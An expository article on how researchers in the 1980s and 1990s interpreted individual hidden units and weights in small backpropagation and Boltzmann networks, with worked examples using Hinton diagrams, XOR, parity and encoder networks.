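# Interpreting individual hidden units and weights in early backpropagation networks

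## Hidden units, weights and what it means to interpret one

An artificial neural network is a set of simple units that pass numbers to one another over weighted connections. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the network's answers match those in a set of examples, so nobody writes out the steps the network follows. What it has learned is stored in the weights, as a long list of numbers. In the mid-1980s, backpropagation made it practical to train networks with layers of units between input and output. Researchers soon began to examine their trained networks to find out what the individual units in those layers represented.

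Early backpropagation networks were small enough to make interpreting their individual units and weights look feasible. *How Neural Networks Learn from Experience* (Hinton, 1992) describes one that recognised handwritten digits with 256 input units (one for each small patch of the image), nine hidden units and ten outputs. It has 2,394 weights, few enough for a person to inspect each one, but it is harder to say whether doing so amounts to understanding the network.

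### What one unit computes

A unit works in two steps. It multiplies each incoming signal by the weight on its connection, adds up the results, and adds a constant, the bias. The total is the unit's net input:

x = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ + b

Here y₁ to yₙ are the activities of the units that feed it, w₁ to wₙ the weights, and b the bias. The unit then squeezes the net input into a number between 0 and 1, its own activity or output. Most early networks used the logistic function for this, an S-shaped (sigmoid) curve:

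y = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A net input of 0 gives an output of 0.5, a large positive one gives nearly 1, and a large negative one gives nearly 0. Positive weights excite the unit and negative weights inhibit it. The bias sets how easily the unit turns on. Hinton (1989) points out in *Connectionist Learning Procedures* that the bias is a threshold with its sign reversed, and that training can treat it as one more weight, on an extra input that is always 1.

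Suppose a unit has three inputs, with weights of +2, −3 and +1, and a bias of −1.5. If the first and third inputs are on (1) and the second is off (0), the net input is 2 + 1 − 1.5 = 1.5 and the output is 0.82. If the second input is also on, the net input falls to −1.5 and the output to 0.18. Both values are the same when all three inputs are off. The output alone therefore doesn't show whether the inputs were all off or the second input's negative weight cancelled the contribution of the other two.

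In a layered network, the input units at the bottom take their values from the example, and the output units at the top give the answer. The units in between are called hidden units.

### Learning by backpropagation

Several people found the procedure independently, Paul Werbos first, around 1974. The version that made it popular came from Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*. Training starts from small random weights. A forward pass sets the input units to an example and computes the activities layer by layer up to the outputs. The error compares each actual output y with the desired output d, summed over all outputs and examples:

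E = ½ Σ (y − d)²

A backward pass then works out the gradient ∂E/∂w for every weight, which is how fast the error would grow if that weight grew a little. The procedure moves each weight a small step the other way:

Δw = −ε ∂E/∂w

The constant ε is the learning rate. Suppose the unit in the example above were an output unit that gave 0.82 when it should have given 1. The gradient for its first weight is the product of the output minus the target (−0.18), the slope of the logistic curve at that point (y(1 − y), about 0.15) and the incoming signal (1). This product is about −0.027, so with ε at 0.5, the weight rises from 2 to about 2.014. Training repeats such steps over the whole set of examples, often a thousand times or more.

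A hidden unit has no desired output, so its error can't be measured directly. Backpropagation computes a substitute by multiplying the error signal of each unit that the hidden unit feeds by the connecting weight, then adding the results. The outgoing weights therefore affect how the incoming weights change during learning, which is a reason to doubt that the unit can be understood from either set alone.

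### Why hidden units posed a new problem

Networks without hidden units tend to give similar outputs to similar inputs, but many tasks require a different mapping. Hinton's 1989 survey gives the example of an object that may be either black or white. The brightness of one pixel is then no evidence for or against the object's presence, and no set of weights running directly from pixels to the output can identify it. The network needs hidden units that respond to relations among pixels, such as edges.

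The perceptrons of the 1960s had "feature analysers" between input and output, but the designer fixed their connections by hand, so nobody needed to find out what they detected. Rumelhart and colleagues use the term hidden unit only for units whose states the task does not specify. The training examples specify the inputs and the desired outputs, and learning "amounts to deciding what these units should represent". *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (1986), a longer account by the same three researchers, raises the question of which hidden units the system actually develops, but says, "We do not yet have definitive answers".

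Random starting weights complicate the interpretation of individual hidden units. They are necessary because hidden units that began with equal weights would receive equal error signals and would never become different from one another. Hinton notes that a task typically has a very large number of qualitatively different perfect solutions. A hidden unit with a clear meaning in one trained network may therefore have no counterpart in another network that learned the same examples from a different random start.

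### Four kinds of evidence about one unit

Interpreting a hidden unit means making a claim about what its activity stands for. The most useful claims name a feature. A nameable feature is a property of the input that a person can state in words and that predicts the unit's activity. Both conditions are necessary. For example, "on whenever its net input is positive" predicts the activity perfectly but is uninformative because it doesn't name a property of the input, while "something to do with shape" is too vague to predict more than very little.

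The evidence for naming a hidden unit can come from its incoming weights, which form its receptive field, or its outgoing weights, which form its projective field. ("Receptive field" comes from neuroscience, and researchers also use it for the set of inputs that drive a unit.) A researcher can also present many inputs and record when the unit is active, or remove the unit and measure how much the network's performance drops. Incoming weights are easiest to interpret in the first hidden layer, where each one connects to an input with a known meaning. In higher layers, they connect to other hidden units, which have to be interpreted first.

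These sources can conflict even for a very simple unit. For example, a zoo's network might have inputs for whether an animal has feathers, has webbed feet and is active at night, and outputs for whether it needs a pond, a high fence or a heated house. One hidden unit has weights of +4 from feathers, +3 from webbed feet and −1 from night activity, with a bias of −5. Its outgoing weight to "heated house" is −5, and its other two outgoing weights are close to zero.

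| Animal | Inputs that are on | Net input | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | feathers, webbed feet | +2 | 0.88 |
| Sparrow | feathers | −1 | 0.27 |
| Sea otter | webbed feet | −2 | 0.12 |
| Owl | feathers, active at night | −2 | 0.12 |
| Badger | active at night | −6 | 0.002 |

Someone who looks at the incoming weights finds the largest on feathers and calls this a bird unit. Someone who goes down the list of activities finds the goose far above the rest and calls it a water-bird unit. The outgoing weights suggest a third name, "hardy animal", since all the unit does is hold the heating output down. (Suppose that every goose, duck and swan in the training examples came from a cold country.)

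"Bird" is the worst of these names. The sparrow and the owl are birds but leave the unit mostly off, and including the bias in the sum would have shown that no single input can bring the activity above one half. "Water bird" predicts the activity well. "Hardy animal" describes how the network uses the unit, but it fails as a description of the input because a tropical duck also produces an activity of 0.88. The unit then wrongly lowers the heating output. A reader needs both "water bird" and "hardy animal" to foresee that mistake.

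Lehky and Sejnowski (1988) stated the general point in the subtitle of *Network model of shape-from-shading*, "neural function arises from both receptive and projective fields". This point is still relevant to large language models. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) compares three ways of describing features in these models, one based on the inputs that activate a feature most and two based on the feature's effect on the output. Combining all three gave the best results on both input-based and output-based tests.

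### Removing a unit

Removal looks like the most direct test, because it measures an effect that other kinds of evidence only suggest. In *Skeletonization*, Mozer and Smolensky (1988) defined the relevance of a unit as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it. They had good reasons not to judge a unit's importance by the size of its outgoing weights. The effects of several large weights can cancel. The receiving units may already be so far on or off that more input hardly changes their activity, or they may have only small outgoing weights themselves. A unit whose activity hardly varies does no more than a bias could.

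One of their experiments shows how poorly an input's weight can indicate its relevance. The network had four inputs, one hidden unit and one output. Input A matched the desired output perfectly, while inputs B, C and D correlated with it at 0.6, 0.2 and 0. Over 100 training runs, the average weights into the hidden unit were 3.15, 1.23, 0.83 and −0.01, roughly following the correlations. Yet removing A raised the error by 5.36, while removing any of the others made almost no difference. Someone reading only the weights would have said that the hidden unit detects A with some help from B and C, but the network did not need that help.

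Relevance scores also depend on the error measure. Mozer and Smolensky trained a network with two hidden units to turn its output on when inputs A and B were both on, or when all four inputs were off. One hidden unit came to handle the first condition, the rule, and the other handled the second, the exception. When they estimated relevance from absolute errors, the rule unit scored 1.49 and the exception unit 0.17. This order is sensible because the rule alone gets 15 of the 16 possible inputs right. With squared errors, the rule unit scored lower than the exception unit, at 0.029 against 0.033. The network learned the exception last, so that case still had the largest error, and squaring made it dominate the total.

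Mozer and Smolensky were also somewhat surprised to find that a network often still met its performance target after they removed a hidden unit, with no further training. The zoo unit shows how this can happen. If the heating output has a bias of −4 and nothing else excites it, its value for a goose is 0.0002 with the hidden unit and 0.018 without it, and both count as off. A small effect on removal is therefore evidence that the network can work without the unit, but poor evidence that the unit carries no feature.

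### Local and distributed representations

The kind of name a unit can have depends on how the network represents things. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) drew the distinction that the field went on to use. In a local representation, one unit stands for one entity. In a distributed representation, a pattern of activity over many units stands for each entity, and each unit helps represent many entities.

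People often assume that the units in a distributed representation are impossible to name, but that depends on how the patterns are assigned. Suppose a network has to represent eight animals. A local scheme needs eight units, each named after its animal. A distributed scheme can manage with three on/off units, which have eight possible patterns between them. If the three units mean "flies", "swims" and "active at night", each has a name, although none stands for an animal. Assigning the eight patterns at random would also distinguish the animals, but each unit would then be on for some set of four, and very few of the 70 possible sets of four have a word to describe them.

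Hinton and colleagues argued for the first kind of code. They said a unit should stand for a set of items where membership in the set implies something about membership in other sets, because connection weights can then express the implication. For example, we can infer something about an animal's feet if we know that it swims, but not if we know only that it belongs to an arbitrary group of four.

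They also gave a reason to expect units that are uninformative when read one at a time. Suppose units have to encode the position of a dot on a plane, and each unit comes on when the dot falls inside its own circular zone. If the zones are scattered and overlap, accuracy is proportional to the number of units times the radius of the zones, so larger zones locate the dot more accurately. For a feature with six dimensions, doubling the radius improves accuracy 32-fold. This holds only while few dots are present at once and each zone is much smaller than the whole plane. Within those limits, a broadly tuned unit is part of an efficient code, even though its own activity narrows down the dot's position very little.

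Hinton identified a weakness in these definitions in 1989. "Local" and "distributed" describe a network relative to some language for talking about it, and one can always invent a new language in which the same network counts as local. An interpreter could then name any unit by coining a term for whatever turns it on. A nameable feature therefore has to be a property that people can state without listing the cases.

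Interpreting a hidden unit in a trained network involves two questions. The first is whether a person can describe what the unit responds to in words that also predict its activity on inputs not used to choose the description. The second is whether that description explains what the network does, given the unit's outgoing weights and the effect of removing the unit.

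## Hinton diagrams and other early pictures of trained weights

A few hundred trained weights are hard to take in as a table of numbers. Researchers most often drew them as a Hinton diagram, which shows each weight as a square on a grey background. White squares represent positive weights and black squares represent negative ones. The area of each square is proportional to the weight's magnitude, so a weight of zero leaves a blank. The squares are arranged to match the network, so a reader can see which inputs affect a unit and in which direction.

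### Reading a small diagram

Suppose a network takes input from a row of five on/off light sensors. This table shows the colour and area of the squares for two of its hidden units.

| Unit | Bias | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Sensor 3 | Sensor 4 | Sensor 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | black, 1 | white, 4 | white, 4 | blank | black, 4 | black, 4 |
| B | black, 2 | black, 1 | black, 1 | white, 4 | black, 1 | black, 1 |

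Unit A has white squares on the left and black ones on the right, so it responds when the left is lit and the right is dark. When only sensors 1 and 2 are on, its net input is 4 + 4 − 1 = 7 and its activity is 0.999. When all five are on, the positive and negative weights cancel, leaving only the bias of −1, and the activity is 0.27. Unit B responds to an isolated spot of light in the middle. Its activity is 0.88 when only sensor 3 is on and 0.12 when all five are on.

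Because weights are drawn as areas, a reader can do these sums by eye. The net input is the white area for the sensors that are on, minus the black area for those sensors, plus the bias. In unit B's row, the four small black squares have the same total area as the one white square, so uniform light doesn't turn the unit on.

The order of the squares also affects how easy the diagram is to read. If the sensors were drawn in the order 3, 1, 4, 2, 5, unit A's row would run blank, white, black, white, black. The weights would be the same, but the contrast between left and right would disappear. Many tasks have no natural order for their inputs, so whoever draws the diagram has to choose one. The best-known weight figure of the period, for a network that learned family relationships, is easy to read partly because it puts each English person directly above an Italian counterpart.

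### Origins in the Boltzmann machine

The layout came from work on a different kind of network, the Boltzmann machine. Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski (1985) described it in *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines*. Its units switch on and off at random, and a unit is more likely to be on when its net input is higher. Each connection has the same weight in both directions. Learning compares how often two units are on together while the training data hold the visible units (the inputs and outputs) in place with how often they are on together while the network runs freely. The weight between them goes up if the first figure is higher and down if it is lower.

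In one figure, Ackley and colleagues used what they called a "recursive notation" to show a small encoder network with four visible units in the top row, two hidden units in the middle and four more visible units at the bottom. Each unit appears as a shaded box that is itself a map of the whole network, so the box has the same layout and is shaped like a capital I. The square at each position shows the weight between the box's unit and the unit at that position. A unit has no connection to itself, so its own position in the box shows its bias.

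Every connection appears twice, once in the box of each unit it joins. For example, a weight of −30 between the first and last units of one row appears as a black square in the top right corner of the first unit's box and in the top left corner of the last unit's. The network has 28 connections and ten biases, so squares fill 66 of the 100 positions, and the rest are blank because those units are not connected. The repetition takes up space, but it lets a reader find all of a unit's weights in one box. Because the weights work in both directions, the box shows the unit's receptive field and its projective field together.

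### What the shifter network's units detect

Hinton and Sejnowski used a variant of this layout in *Learning and Relearning in Boltzmann Machines* (1986) for the shifter network, which had to recognise how a pattern had moved. The network has two rows of eight visible units. The first row holds a random pattern, and the second holds the same pattern moved one place left, one place right, or not at all. Anything that moves off one end reappears at the other. Three more visible units represent the possible answers.

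In the shifter network, the evidence for an answer lies in pairs of input units, one from each row. No single input is evidence by itself, as in Hinton's example of an object that may be black or white. The network has 24 hidden units to represent the pairs.

The figure shows each hidden unit as a box of 20 squares. Two rows of squares at the bottom show its weights to the two rows of eight units, three squares above them show its weights to the three answer units, and one square at the top left shows its threshold. The boxes have no squares for weights between hidden units because those units are not connected to one another. The figure has 480 squares in total.

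In their caption, Hinton and Sejnowski explain the first box. The unit responds most strongly when the fourth unit of the first row and the fifth unit of the second row are both on, and it supports the answer "shift right". It also has negative weights, which make it less likely to turn on when something else would explain why those two inputs are active.

A calculation shows why the negative weights help. Suppose that each unit in the first row is on with probability 0.3, independently of the others, and that the three shifts are equally common. If the fourth unit of the first row and the fifth unit of the second are both on, the probability of a right shift rises from 0.33 to 0.625. If the fifth unit of the first row is also on, the probability of a right shift falls to 0.43, the same as for no shift, because the pattern may not have moved. A negative weight (black square) from that unit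 therefore makes the hidden unit's activity better evidence for a right shift.

This is an unusually easy case for interpreting weights. All the inputs are 0 or 1, those within a row are independent of one another, and the experimenters knew what a good feature would look like. The description "on at four, then on at five" accounts for both the incoming weights and the answer the unit supports. But it covers only one box out of 24, and Hinton and Sejnowski chose that box because its weights are easy to understand.

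### When the name came into use

The name "Hinton diagrams" was in print by 1989, when Wejchert and Tesauro used it in *Neural Network Visualization*, in quotation marks and with a citation to the first volume of *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), which contains the shifter network. The term was still not fully settled in 1992, when Whittington and Spracklen, in *Applying visualization techniques to the development of real-world artificial neural networks applications*, wrote of "Hinton boxes" and counted them among the "comparatively simple models" to which the field had limited itself. Bremner and colleagues used "Hinton diagrams" in the title of a 1994 article, and the term soon became common in software. Nabney's Netlab toolbox, with a copyright notice running from 1996 to 2001, included a demonstration that plotted a Hinton diagram for a network with random weights.

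### Bond diagrams and animation

Wejchert and Tesauro criticised Hinton diagrams because the position of a square may be only indirectly related to the structure of the network, and because a still picture is a poor way to follow learning. They proposed the bond diagram to address the first problem. Each unit is a circle whose area is proportional to the unit's threshold. Triangles point from each circle towards the units it connects to, and a triangle's length shows the size of the weight while its colour shows the sign.

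One of their examples is a network that learned the majority function, which outputs 1 only when more than half the inputs are on. The bond diagram shows nearly equal positive weights together with the threshold that balances them, drawn as a large circle at the output. With five inputs and weights of 4, for example, two active inputs supply 8 and three supply 12, so the threshold must lie between 8 and 12.

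*Preliminary Research*, a student report from around 2000 on software for drawing networks, criticizes bond diagrams for using different shapes for biases and weights, which makes it harder to compare their sizes and judge by eye whether they balance. Hinton diagrams use squares for both. The report also objects that bond diagrams cannot show the units' activities for a particular input, without which it is difficult to see how a network solves or fails to solve a specific problem.

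Wejchert and Tesauro animated their diagrams to follow learning, which could show when a run went wrong; the final weights alone could not. In a network that learned to recognise symmetrical patterns, the signs of the weights into the hidden units settled early and their relative sizes later. When training failed, one hidden unit had usually acquired the wrong signs, and the learning procedure could not correct them.

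Wejchert and Tesauro also plotted each hidden unit's path through training as a line of dots, which they called a trajectory diagram. Each weight is a vector along one spoke of a wheel, and the vectors add up to one point in the plane. The point's colour shows the network's error. They acknowledged that different sets of weights can land on the same point. If the six spokes are evenly spaced, for example, six equal weights of any size land in the centre, as do six zeros. The diagram is therefore useful for comparing training runs but cannot identify what a unit detects.

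### Drawing what a unit does to its inputs

In *Visualizing Learning and Computation in Artificial Neural Networks*, Craven and Shavlik (1992) surveyed the methods then in use. Besides Hinton and bond diagrams, they covered hyperplane diagrams and response-function plots, which show the effect of the weights on possible inputs.

A hyperplane diagram takes the inputs as axes and draws the boundary where a hidden unit's net input is zero. *Representing the Input Space at the Hidden Units*, a tutorial page, explains that the boundary is a line for two inputs and a plane for three, and that changing the bias shifts it. A unit with weights of 2 and 2 and a bias of −3 has its boundary where the two inputs add up to 1.5. Plotting the training examples on the same axes shows which ones fall on the active side. The reader no longer has to add the bias in by eye, a step that was skipped when the zoo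 unit was labeled "bird".

The boundary does not show how sharply the unit responds. Weights of 4 and 4 with a bias of −6 give the same line, but when both inputs are 1 the activity is 0.88 instead of 0.73. A Hinton diagram would show the difference as larger squares. Hyperplane diagrams also cannot be drawn directly for more than three inputs. In *Case studies in the use of a hyperplane animator for neural network research*, Pratt and Nicodemus (1994) used two-input networks to watch learning geometrically and develop hypotheses about it.

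A response-function plot shows activity as shading or height over the whole range of inputs, so it shows how sharp the response is. The same idea works for an entire network. Plate and colleagues (2000), in *Visualizing the Function Computed by a Feedforward Neural Network*, plotted how smoking and drinking affected a network's estimate of lung cancer risk. Their method shows the effect of each input and helps to identify interactions between inputs. Because it uses only the inputs and outputs, it works for any predictive model but provides no evidence about what an individual hidden unit does.

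Craven and Shavlik also used pictures to study knowledge-based networks, whose connections and starting weights come from a set of approximately correct rules. They found these networks easier to interpret than ordinary ones because a reader can relate the pictures to the rules. The units have names before training begins, so the reader checks whether each name still fits, which is easier than naming a unit that started from random weights.

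### Colour displays and the problem of scale

By the mid-1990s, users of the Stuttgart Neural Network Simulator (SNNS) could open a picture of a network's weights from a menu. According to the 1995 manual, under *Weight Display*, black-and-white screens showed a Hinton diagram, with filled squares for positive weights and empty frames for negative ones. On colour screens, all the squares were the same size, and their colours ran from bright red for large negative weights through white for zero to bright green for large positive weights. Sending units ran along the top and receiving units down the sides. Clicking on a square showed the weight's exact value.

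The equal squares keep small weights visible, and the exact values mean readers don't have to judge a size or shade by eye. SNNS set the largest size of the Hinton squares automatically to make good use of the screen, so a weight of 2 in one picture can look as large as a weight of 20 in another. Comparing two networks, or two stages of training, requires a common scale.

Showing weights as areas causes mistakes even within one picture because, as *Preliminary Research* points out, people misjudge areas more easily than lengths. For the area of a square to be proportional to the weight, its side must be proportional to the weight's square root. Weights of 9 and 1 then have sides of 3 and 1, and a reader who compares widths will think that one weight is three times the other. Readers also need to know which rule the program uses, because the larger square has 81 times the area if the sides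 are proportional to the weights, but only three times the area if the areas are proportional to the square roots of the weights.

### When an accurate picture still misleads

The size of a weight's square in a Hinton diagram can be a poor guide to an input's influence if the inputs are on different scales. Suppose a medical network takes age in years, with a weight of 0.05, and smoking as 0 or 1, with a weight of 1.5. The square for smoking is 30 times as large as the square for age. Yet going from age 20 to age 80 changes the net input by 3, twice as much as smoking does. Multiplying each weight by the range of its input before drawing would make the age square larger.

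Correlated inputs can hide a strong influence by dividing it among their weights. If a unit needs a contribution of 3 from some property and only one input carries that property, its weight will be 3. If ten identical inputs carry it, backpropagation changes all ten weights by the same amount at each step, and from small starting values they end up near 0.3 each. A reader looking for large squares could miss all ten. A reader could also make the opposite mistake and treat a visible weight as important when it isn't. In Mozer and Smolensky's experiment, inputs that merely correlated with the useful one acquired visible weights that the network did not need.

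Large squares can also belong to a unit that hardly responds to its inputs. For example, a unit with weights of +4 and −3 from two on/off inputs and a bias of +10 always has a net input between 7 and 14, so its activity never falls below 0.999. The unit is saturated, meaning it stays on the flat part of the logistic curve. The large bias square suggests that the unit may be saturated, and a list of its activities would show whether it is.

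Cancellation is harder to spot because it involves more than one unit. Suppose two hidden units have almost the same incoming weights and are both at 0.9, with outgoing weights of +6 and −5.8 to the same output unit. Together they add 0.18 to its net input. A third hidden unit with the same activity and an outgoing weight of 1 adds five times as much, although its square in the diagram is far smaller. But if some input lowers the second unit to 0.5 and leaves the first at 0.9, the pair's contribution jumps to 2.5. The pair's effect on the output therefore depends mainly on the difference between the two units' activities, and a reader has to compare their incoming weights to find what causes that difference.

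## Reading the solutions of XOR, parity and encoder networks

A reader looking at a drawing of weights still has to work out how several units combine. When a network has only a few hidden units, a person can do this by hand for every possible input and check that the explanation always gives the right answer. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, the 1986 chapter by Rumelhart and colleagues, contains several networks this small, most of which take short strings of ones and zeros as input.

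### XOR with one hidden unit

XOR ("exclusive or") has two inputs, and its output should be on when exactly one of them is on. A single unit cannot compute it. Let the two weights be w₁ and w₂ and the bias b, and suppose the unit is on when its net input is above zero. It must be off when neither input is on, so b is zero or negative. It must be on for each input alone, so w₁ + b and w₂ + b are both positive. Adding these gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, and therefore w₁ + w₂ + b > −b ≥ 0. The unit is then also on when both inputs are on, which is wrong. According to *Learning XOR* (Bland, 1998), XOR and its opposite are the only two of the 16 possible on/off functions of two inputs that a single unit cannot compute.

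A network can compute XOR with one hidden unit if the inputs also connect directly to the output. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams published such a solution in a 1985 report and again in their 1986 chapter. Each input has a weight of −6.4 to the hidden unit and −4.2 to the output. The hidden unit has a bias of 2.2 and a weight of −9.4 to the output, which has a bias of 6.3. Training took 558 passes through the four input patterns.

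| First input | Second input | Hidden net input | Hidden activity | Output net input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.2 | 0.90 | −2.2 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0 | −4.2 | 0.01 | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 1 | −4.2 | 0.01 | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1 | −10.6 | 0.00 | −2.1 | 0.11 |

All four answers are correct. A logistic unit would need infinite weights to reach exactly 0 or 1, so the training targets were 0.1 and 0.9.

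The hidden unit is on only when neither input is on, so "neither" is a good name for it. Through the direct connections, one active input lowers the output's net input from 6.3 to 2.1, and two lower it to −2.1. Without the hidden unit, the output would therefore compute "not both", which differs from XOR only when neither input is on. The hidden unit turns the output off in that case. Its incoming weights, activity, outgoing weight and the effect of removing it all support the name.

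Another XOR network of the same shape can have a different hidden unit. Before describing the learned solution, Rumelhart and colleagues gave a hand-designed one in which the hidden unit comes on when both inputs are on. A single trained network can also contain both kinds of hidden unit. In their negation problem, one input determines whether the network should copy or reverse three other inputs, which amounts to three XOR problems side by side. Two of the hidden units learned to detect "neither" and the third "both".

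### Two hidden units and a failed run

Without direct connections, an XOR network needs at least two hidden units. In Bland's example, one hidden unit detects "not both", the other detects "at least one", and the output comes on when both hidden units are on. Another solution uses "first without second" and "second without first". Bland counted the possible solutions. If every unit acts as a switch, each of the three can compute 14 functions, which gives 2,744 combinations. Sixteen of them compute XOR, but these are only eight different solutions, each in two versions with the hidden units swapped. Each of the eight functions that depend on both inputs appears as a hidden unit in at least one solution, so we can infer little about what a network's hidden units detect from the fact that it computes XOR.

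Treating units as switches can also hide what a unit does. Bland gives a network whose first hidden unit detects "not both" and whose second has weights of −5 and −5 and a bias of −0.5. The second unit's activity is 0.38 when neither input is on and nearly zero otherwise. Its weight to the output is −37, so an activity of 0.38 contributes −14, which turns the output off when neither input is on. With this unit, all four outputs are within about 0.005 of the right answer. Someone who counts any activity below one half as off would call the unit permanently off and ignore it.

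Rumelhart and colleagues trained XOR networks hundreds of times and saw only two failures. Both were in networks with two hidden units and no direct connections, and they ended in the same state, where the second input has weights of about 9 to both hidden units. The first input has weights of −2.0 and 4.3, the hidden biases are 2.0 and −0.1, the outgoing weights are −4.5 and 5.3, and the output bias is −0.8.

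The network works when the second input is off, giving an output of 0.10 when the first input is also off and 0.90 when it is on. When the second input is on, it drives both hidden units almost fully on regardless of the first input. The output's net input is then −4.5 + 5.3 − 0.8 = 0, so the output is 0.5 in both remaining cases. The fault is in the incoming weights, because the hidden units no longer carry any usable information about the first input and no choice of outgoing weights could recover it. Training doesn't repair this easily, because the two cases push the output in opposite directions by the same amount and saturated hidden units barely respond to small changes in their weights.

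Rumelhart and colleagues called this state a local minimum, meaning a set of weights that no small change can improve. Later work disputes the description. Hamey's *XOR has no local minima* proves the claim in its title, and Bland found a downhill route to a solution from every supposed minimum he tested. *The local minima of the error surface of the 2-2-1 XOR network* (Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers, 1999) uses a definition that includes flat regions, and local minima do exist under that definition. They occur where one or both hidden units are saturated for at least two of the four inputs, as in the failed runs. Even so, a strictly downhill path leads from every finite set of weights to zero error. The saturation explains the wrong answers under either definition, so it matters more than the choice of definition to someone reading the weights. *The Error Surface of the Simplest XOR Network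 Has Only Global Minima* (1996) proves that the network with one hidden unit and direct connections has no such local minima.

### Parity: hidden units that count

The parity problem extends XOR to more inputs. The output should be on when an odd number of inputs are on, so changing any one input changes the answer.

Rumelhart and colleagues drew an idealised version of the solution their networks found. With four inputs there are four hidden units, and each input connects to every hidden unit with a weight of +1. The hidden biases are −0.5, −1.5, −2.5 and −3.5, so the first hidden unit comes on when at least one input is on, the second when at least two are on, and so on. The weights from the hidden units to the output are +1, −1, +1 and −1, and the output's bias is −0.5.

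The input 1101, for example, has three ones. The first three hidden units are on and the fourth is off, so their combined input to the output unit is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. The bias lowers this to 0.5, which is above zero, so the output unit correctly turns on. A fourth active input would turn on the last hidden unit, and the total would fall to −0.5.

The network that Rumelhart and colleagues trained on four inputs counts the inputs that are off. This works equally well because, with four inputs, the number off is odd whenever the number on is odd. Its hidden units also came out in a scrambled order. The table gives each unit's name, based on the activities they printed, and the sign its outgoing weight must have. The last column shows how many of the 16 possible inputs the network would get wrong without that unit, assuming idealised outgoing weights of +1 and −1.

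| Hidden unit | On when | Outgoing weight | Errors if removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | at least two inputs are off | negative | 7 |
| 2 | all four inputs are off | negative | 1 |
| 3 | at least one input is off | positive | 8 |
| 4 | at least three inputs are off | positive | 4 |

For 1101, only unit 3 is on, and the output is again correct.

Each hidden unit here can be described exactly, but none of the descriptions involves odd or even. Parity appears only when the output unit adds the four activities with alternating signs. Removing a unit is also a poor way to judge its role. Unit 2 does the same kind of job as the others, but it looks almost unnecessary when removed because it matters for only one input pattern.

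The researchers had not thought of the counting solution before they examined the trained network. But training may not usually produce it. cybertronai's *Hinton Problems* (2026), an informal online catalogue of rebuilt experiments, reports that its parity network learned the task but developed the counting code only partly. The catalogue's verdicts are self-reported and software agents wrote most of the programs, so this is weak evidence about how often the code appears.

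### Encoders and arbitrary codes

In an encoder network, exactly one of N inputs is on, and the network must turn on the matching output through a small layer of hidden units. If each hidden unit is either on or off, h units can form 2ʰ patterns, so the network needs at least log₂N of them to tell N inputs apart. Four inputs need two hidden units, and eight need three.

Ackley and colleagues introduced the encoder task in their 1985 paper on Boltzmann machines. Each network is named after its layer sizes, so the small encoder in their weight diagram is the 4-2-4 encoder.

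| Network | Result | Learning cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 4-2-4 | four different codes in all 250 runs | median 110, longest 1,810 |
| 4-3-4 | four well-spaced codes in all 200 runs | median 270, longest 1,090 |
| 8-3-8 | eight different codes in 16 of 20 runs, seven in the others | median 1,570 to find all eight |
| 40-10-40 | 98.6% of messages correct | not comparable |

The 8-3-8 encoder had trouble because it had no spare codes. A set of weights that gives two messages the same code is almost as good as a full solution and much easier to find. The 4-3-4 encoder had eight codes for four messages, and it always settled on codes that differ from each other in at least two units, such as 000, 011, 101 and 110. If one hidden unit takes the wrong state, it therefore produces an unused code instead of the code for another message. The extra unit made the code more reliable but did not make the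 meaning of any hidden unit clearer.

Any of the 24 ways to assign the four codes to the four messages solves the 4-2-4 encoder. Suppose message A has the code 10 and message B has 01. Swapping the weights from their input units exchanges the codes, and swapping the weights to their output units restores the correct answers. Both versions suit the task equally well, because each message is a single active unit and no two messages are more alike than any other two. Chance events in training determine which code each message gets.

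A hidden unit in this network is on for two of the four messages. If these are A and C, they have nothing in common except that they turn the unit on, so the unit represents no nameable feature. The weights are still easy to read as a codebook. For example, the message whose code has both hidden units off gets no support from them, and Ackley and colleagues found that its visible units had acquired positive biases to compensate.

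Some weights are easier to explain by how the network learned. In the 4-2-4 network that Ackley and colleagues drew, the first and fourth visible units still shared a code after 60 learning cycles. When two messages share a code, their visible units come on together too often while the network runs freely, so the learning rule makes the weight between them more negative. This pushes their codes apart. The weight of −30 between those two units in the finished diagram comes from this process and is unrelated to the meaning of either message.

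### Rebuilding the 4-2-4 encoder in 2026

The same online project rebuilt this network and got very different results. According to cybertronai's *4-2-4 encoder*, only 6 of 30 single starts (20%) gave each of the four messages its own code. In the rest, at least two messages shared a code. Training for 200, 400 or 800 passes made no difference. When the program could make up to five attempts, each from new random weights, about 65% of runs succeeded, close to the 67% expected from five independent attempts at 20% each.

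This does not refute the original 250 out of 250, because the two networks were trained differently. Ackley and colleagues let theirs settle while gradually lowering its randomness, then measured how often units were on together. The 2026 version uses contrastive divergence, a later shortcut that takes only a few sampling steps from each training example. The restarts also differ from the original procedure.

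The project's list of differences from the 1985 network omits another one. The page describes that network as having connections only between visible and hidden units, but Ackley and colleagues state that the units within each visible group were also fully connected to one another. Those connections pushed messages that shared a code toward different codes. The low success rate could therefore come from the new training method, the lack of these connections or both, and the experiment cannot show which. It does confirm that in a successful solution, the two visible units for each message have the same pattern of signs in their weights to the hidden units, and that this pattern is the message's code.

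### Activities between on and off

Backpropagation can solve the encoder without limiting the hidden units to on/off values. In the 8-3-8 network that Rumelhart and colleagues published, the middle hidden unit is on for four messages and off for the other four. When it is on, the other two units take the values (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), the corners of a square. When it is off, they take the values (0.5, 0), (0.5, 1), (1, 0.5) and (0, 0.5), the midpoints of the square's sides.

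All eight codes are different, but rounding would hide this. Two messages would share the code 000 if every 0.5 were rounded down, and two would share 101 if every 0.5 were rounded up. A reader who sorted the units into on and off would therefore conclude that the network had failed. In the 2026 catalogue, the rebuilt version of this network reproduced all its messages, although only 70% of runs passed a strict test for eight different codes. Intermediate values may explain why the other runs failed the test.

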